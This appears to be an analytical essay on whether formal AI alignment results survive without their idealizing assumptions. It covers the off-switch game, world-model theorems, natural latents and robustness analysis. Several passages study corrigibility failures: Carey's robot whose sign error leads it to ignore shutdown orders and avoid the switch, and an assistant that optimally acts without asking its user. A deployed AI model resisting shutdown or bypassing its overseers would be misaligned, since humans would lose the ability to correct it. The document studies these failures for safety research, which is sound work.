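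People can also look unreliable when they have to choose between options they cannot compare. Training for language models often requires this by making people pick the better of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose this way will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently the next time. In the off-switch game, that would give the robot less reason to defer to her. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on the task could outweigh it. That priority would avoid the comparison between human and machine error, but the robot would still have to learn or receive it correctly.

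### A robot that is unsure about the wrong thing

The theorem about the rational human needs more than uncertainty. The robot's beliefs also have to be correct, in the sense that its probabilities match the way the person's utility function really varies. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when a programming error makes them wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

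In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that a sign error leads the robot to believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with this error is still uncertain, but both values it considers are better than the safe action and shutdown. It treats an order to shut down as evidence about which of the two values is right, and neither gives it a reason to obey. The human therefore loses 50 units in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 to her, she can expect to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

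Realizability fails here because the true utility function is not among the robot's hypotheses. More evidence about the human won't fix this. Carey found that a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders does better. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey also considered compensating the robot for shutdown with as much reward as it would otherwise have expected. The robot then accepts the switch if avoiding it is even slightly worse, and avoids the switch if doing so is even slightly better.

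Carey concluded that shutdown should rely on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified. That seems right, since an off switch is most useful when something else in the design has gone wrong, and a theorem that requires the robot's beliefs to be correct gives no assurance in those cases.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, makes a related assumption explicit. It gives four conditions under which a value-learning agent never keeps running when an attentive human would want it off:

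- The agent can work out the human's values from its observations.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The human doesn't ask for shutdown unnecessarily.
- The agent knows what the human has observed.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rational human but gives each side private information. In its main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, while the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

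| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the same user policy gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policies, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

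The original conclusion still holds when the user knows everything the assistant knows. In that case, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer, even if both are ignorant of other important facts. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows.

Garber and colleagues show that telling the user more can make the assistant defer less. In their example, they add a version 1.1 to the file-deletion game and change the payoffs. When the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant asks about both kinds of code, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the full number, the best policy is to ask about one kind and run the other immediately, which raises the average to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send her a limited message first. If it can tell her everything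 it has observed, it can again always defer.

When the assistant bypasses the user in these games, she benefits too, because both players have the same payoffs. Bypassing her becomes a concern if the payoffs leave out part of what she wants, which Garber and colleagues consider likely for most ways of writing down human preferences. Their model also assumes that asking her carries no penalty and that the game lasts only one round. Their results still refute the universal claim without assuming any human error, since the assistant may have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person who lacks some of its information.

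## What shows that a result survives without its idealization

The off-switch game is small enough that theorists can work out how a person's mistakes affect its result. Most theorems are too complicated for this, so theorists often have to rely on indirect signs that a conclusion will carry over to less ideal agents, and each of these signs can mislead.

### Small departures from the ideal

One good sign is continuity, which means that a small departure from the ideal changes the conclusion only a little. In the off-switch game, the value of deferring to a person changes continuously with her error rate, but the robot's decision can change abruptly. If a perfect person starts to err 1 percent of the time, the value of deferring to her falls by only 0.1, but that is enough to rule out deferring for a robot that is certain the action is good.

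In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem that does better on this test. In this theorem, which Levine presents, an observer recovers a causal model of the environment from an agent's choices. The agent knows how its environment has been altered but is not retrained, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The observer has to know the agent's utility function.

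The method is to find the point at which the agent switches its prediction. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether it will rain and 0 otherwise. It rains on 20 percent of days, which the observer doesn't know. She tells the agent that a machine will force rain with probability α and otherwise leave the weather alone, so the chance of rain is 0.2 + 0.8α. As α increases, an agent with no regret switches from "dry" to "rain" when this chance passes 1/2, at α = 0.375, and the observer can calculate the 20 percent from that value. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch anywhere between 0.3625 and 0.3875, so her estimate could be anywhere from 18.4 to 21.6 percent. Doubling the regret roughly doubles that range.

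In the general theorem, the error is likewise linear in δ, the limit on the agent's regret, when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a model with small errors is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly with those errors.

The causal graph is more sensitive to small errors, because an arrow in it is either there or not. If humidity changes the chance of rain by one percentage point and the estimates may be off by two, the observer can't tell whether humidity matters. So if the agent has any regret at all, its behavior may not determine the exact graph, but it still determines a model without the weakest links.

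Continuity in δ also tests only one of the theorem's premises. The theorem still assumes that the agent can cope with alterations to every variable in the environment, and that its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer alterations would still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

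### Longer goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. It achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

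√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Roughly, the observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability P. One bet is that the door will open on more than k of n pushes, and the other is that it will open on at most k. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A good agent picks the more likely bet, so its choice changes when k is near Pn. An agent that often fails may switch too early or too late, but only by an amount comparable to the random variation in the count. That variation grows as √n, so as a share of n it shrinks as 1/√n.

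For P = 1/2, the bound in percentage points is:

| Goal depth n | Agent is optimal | Agent succeeds half as often as the best agent | Agent succeeds a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 14 | 32 |
| 501 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 5,001 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

An agent that usually fails at very long goals reveals more about the transition probabilities than an optimal agent limited to shorter goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach with its next action and still reveal nothing about those probabilities.

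The theorem's error bound is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the goals have a depth of 1,001, then even for an optimal agent the bound is about 1.4 in 1,000, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without knowing about an unlikely accident.

### An approximate claim that was wrong

Exact theorems about natural latents would have little use without approximate versions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts must translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but each explains them with a different hidden variable, or latent. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

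- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate regions of the gas. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation, because Bob's latent must determine anything that can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, since Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent.

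Real samples of gas give slightly different temperature readings, and *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a post offering prizes for solving a related question, calls the exact redundancy conditions too restrictive to have much practical relevance. The approximate theorem measures each failure in bits. If Bob's latent misses mediation by *a* bits, and each observable leaves at most *b* bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most *a* + 2*b* bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Alice's latent is which side came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

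A related claim had to be corrected. A looser definition of a natural latent replaces redundancy with the requirement that once someone knows either observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. This allows the latent to include noise. If two newspapers report the winner of an election, then "the winner, plus the result of a coin toss nobody saw" meets the definition, although neither newspaper reveals the toss. When the conditions hold exactly, a noise-free latent always exists too, which in this example is the winner. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove the same for approximate latents. Their proof relied on a lemma from their post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which stated that redrawing the latent using only one observable increases its redundancy error at most ninefold.

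Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the lemma was false. Its proof scaled all the errors down toward zero, then used an approximation that is valid when two distributions are nearly equal. But scaling two small probabilities down together leaves their ratio unchanged, so one can still be ten times the other. In their first counterexample, an error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found cases where it grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell wrote at the time that they were more than 80 percent sure the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. The flaw did not affect the theorem about translation, which has a separate proof.

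Whether the lemma holds depends on how one measures error. The original used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives little weight to outcomes that the true distribution makes rare, even if the other distribution makes them common. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) instead used a measure that compares both distributions with their average. He proved that each new error is then at most five times the sum of the old ones. He wasn't sure this was the right measure and wanted a better justification for it. That seems wise, since a theorist who can pick the measure afterward can make some discontinuous results look continuous.

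The larger claim turned out to be true under the original measure. Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches had suggested this, since the total error of the best noise-free latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best noisy one. In 2026 Lorell used language models to find a proof and checked it in Lean. The proof gave a factor of 1,771, which later work reduced to 96. The size of the factor matters because a factor of 1,771 allows an error of 0.001 bits to become about 1.8 bits, more than the one bit that a yes-or-no answer can contain, while a factor of 2 allows only 0.002 bits.

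### When "eventually" and "efficient" are empty

A guarantee about the limit doesn't restrict what happens before it, so theorists often also require the agent to run in polynomial time. This requirement can also have no effect, because Pitt's delaying trick, which Kosoy and Pathak describe in a footnote, turns an impractically slow learner into one that is formally efficient.

Suppose a learner needs 2ᵈ steps of computation to find a good policy for a problem of size d. The usual definition of polynomial time lets its running time be polynomial in both d and the number of rounds played, T. The learner can therefore play arbitrarily for 2ᵈ rounds and then do its computation, which takes no more steps than the number of rounds already played. For a given d, the number of arbitrary rounds is fixed, so the learner's average regret still goes to zero as T grows. It now runs in polynomial time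 and learns in the limit, but the computation is no faster. With d = 50 and one round per second, it would start learning after about 36 million years.

Kosoy and Pathak rule out the trick by requiring regret to be at most a polynomial in the problem's size times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. A learner that is still waiting after nearly 2ᵈ rounds may have regret close to T. The polynomial would then have to be at least about 2^(αd), which grows faster than any polynomial in d.

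Even a learner too slow to be useful can meet this stricter definition. Leaving aside the polynomial factor, a learner with α = 0.01 has an average regret of T^(−0.01) per round, which takes 10^100 rounds to fall to 0.1. With α = 1/2, it takes 100 rounds. An asymptotic result is therefore much more informative when it comes with a rate and explicit constants. A lower bound also helps. In the theory of debate, a lower bound shows that no better analysis could remove the exponential number of human judgments under the same assumptions.

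### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, then in general it is no longer desirable to meet the others. An agent that meets nine of ten ideal conditions therefore won't necessarily behave better than one that meets eight.

The standard illustration is a polluting monopolist. Suppose people will buy Q tons of a product at a price of 10 − Q dollars a ton, each ton costs $2 to make, and the pollution from each ton does $4 of damage. The best output is 4 tons, where the last ton is worth the $6 it costs society. The monopolist also makes 4 tons, because that maximizes its profit of (10 − Q − 2)Q. Perfect competition is one of the ideal conditions, but introducing it without a tax on pollution would push the price down to $2 and output up to 8 tons, reducing total benefit minus total cost from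 $8 to zero.

Carey's faulty robot has a similar problem. Its sign error gives it wrong beliefs that make it overrate the risky action, so better optimization leads to worse results. If the robot optimizes perfectly, it always takes that action, which is really worth 2 or −50, for an average of −24. If it tossed a coin between that action and the safe one, which is worth 1, the average would be −11.5.

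The philosopher Julia Staffel, in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), examines whether thinkers who can't have fully coherent probabilities still benefit from getting closer to them. She argues that they do, provided that they reduce their incoherence in the right way. Take the earlier reasoner who gave φ a probability of 30 percent and "not φ" 50 percent. One can measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

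| Probabilities of φ and "not φ" | Inaccuracy if φ is true | Inaccuracy if φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 35% and 55% | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The nearest coherent pair is 40 and 60 percent. Moving straight toward it reduces inaccuracy whether or not φ is true, even if the reasoner stops halfway. Stopping halfway also cuts the guaranteed loss to a bookmaker from 20 cents to 10. Moving to 50 and 50 percent also removes the incoherence, but leaves the reasoner less accurate than before if φ is false.

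Approximate coherence can therefore be valuable without full coherence, which is encouraging for theories of ideal reasoning. But a bounded agent may not be able to find the right direction, because even checking whether a large set of probabilities is coherent is NP-hard. The argument also covers only one ideal, coherence. An agent may also fall short in its evidence, its goals or its ability to plan, and Carey's robot shows how improving one of these can do harm while another is defective. Theorems that relax one assumption at a time have the same limitation, because in Kosoy and Pathak's bandits, planning on a cube can become intractable only when the assumptions of complete hypotheses and unlimited computing power are both dropped.

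### Agreement between models

Another approach is to derive the same conclusion from several models with different false assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins defended this approach in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later generalized the idea to any result that several independent methods support. Michael Weisberg described three steps for applying it to models: finding the property they share, looking for the common structure that produces it, and checking how far the result depends on the remaining details.

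Weisberg's main example concerns predators and prey. In the simplest model, the average number of prey depends on the predators' death rate, and the average number of predators depends on the prey's growth rate. A poison that kills both therefore raises the number of prey relative to predators. Several more complicated models lead to the same conclusion, which suggests that it comes from how the two populations are linked rather than from a simplification.

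Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that the models in such a group are rarely independent, because they usually share some false assumptions. Agreement among the models can't show that a shared assumption is harmless, since every model makes it. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova concluded that robustness analysis is a good way to find hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. Wimsatt had recognized this danger himself when he discussed a set of models in which natural selection between groups looked weak, and which turned out to share assumptions unfavorable to it.

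Their objection applies to several results in formal alignment theory. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of perfect optimization from the argument about power, and Tarsney dropped the assumption that rewards add up over time. But most of the resulting theorems predict what real machines will do only if the machines' goals are spread fairly evenly, so agreement among the theorems is no evidence that training spreads goals that way. CliqueBot, FairBot and the programs that simulate their opponents reach cooperation by very different means, but they all need to see the opponent's actual code, so their agreement doesn't show that cooperation survives without it. When Duclaux and colleagues dropped the assumption that programs can see each other's code, they found conditions under which no cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma remains.

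The two world-model theorems complement each other better. The 2024 theorem allows hidden variables but not decisions that change the environment, while the 2025 theorem allows such decisions but not hidden variables. Their conclusions differ, though, because the 2025 theorem recovers transition probabilities, which usually aren't enough to determine which of two variables that change together is the cause. Both theorems also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. That assumption is clearly essential here, since, as Levine notes, no one can recover both the goal and the model from behavior alone without further assumptions, because many pairs of them fit the same behavior.

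### What an experiment can add

An experiment on a system that doesn't meet a theorem's premises can neither refute nor confirm the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people learn new words from a handful of examples and that neural networks appear to contain many concepts people recognize. This is good evidence that concepts often translate between minds, but weaker evidence that natural latents are the reason.

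An experiment can, however, show that a conclusion doesn't need a particular premise. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. No matter how much they were trained, the agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so δ was 1 and the 2025 theorem guaranteed nothing. But their average regret was low, and the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) then proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret over a suitable family of goals.

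Computer searches played a similar role for natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell had seen numerical counterexamples to their lemma but took them for rounding errors. Gillen made the same assumption and spent a day looking for the bug in his own code. Only a calculation with much higher precision convinced them that the counterexamples were real. People who dispute whether experiments can test work on agent foundations tend to overlook that experiments can check the mathematics before anyone applies it to a machine.

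Testing the world-model theorems on a deployed system would be much harder. To find δ, researchers need to know how well the best possible policy would do, and to check the recovered model, they need the true transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues had both because they generated the environment. In a hospital or a stock market, nobody has either, so an observer could extract a model from a capable agent's choices but couldn't tell how accurate it is.
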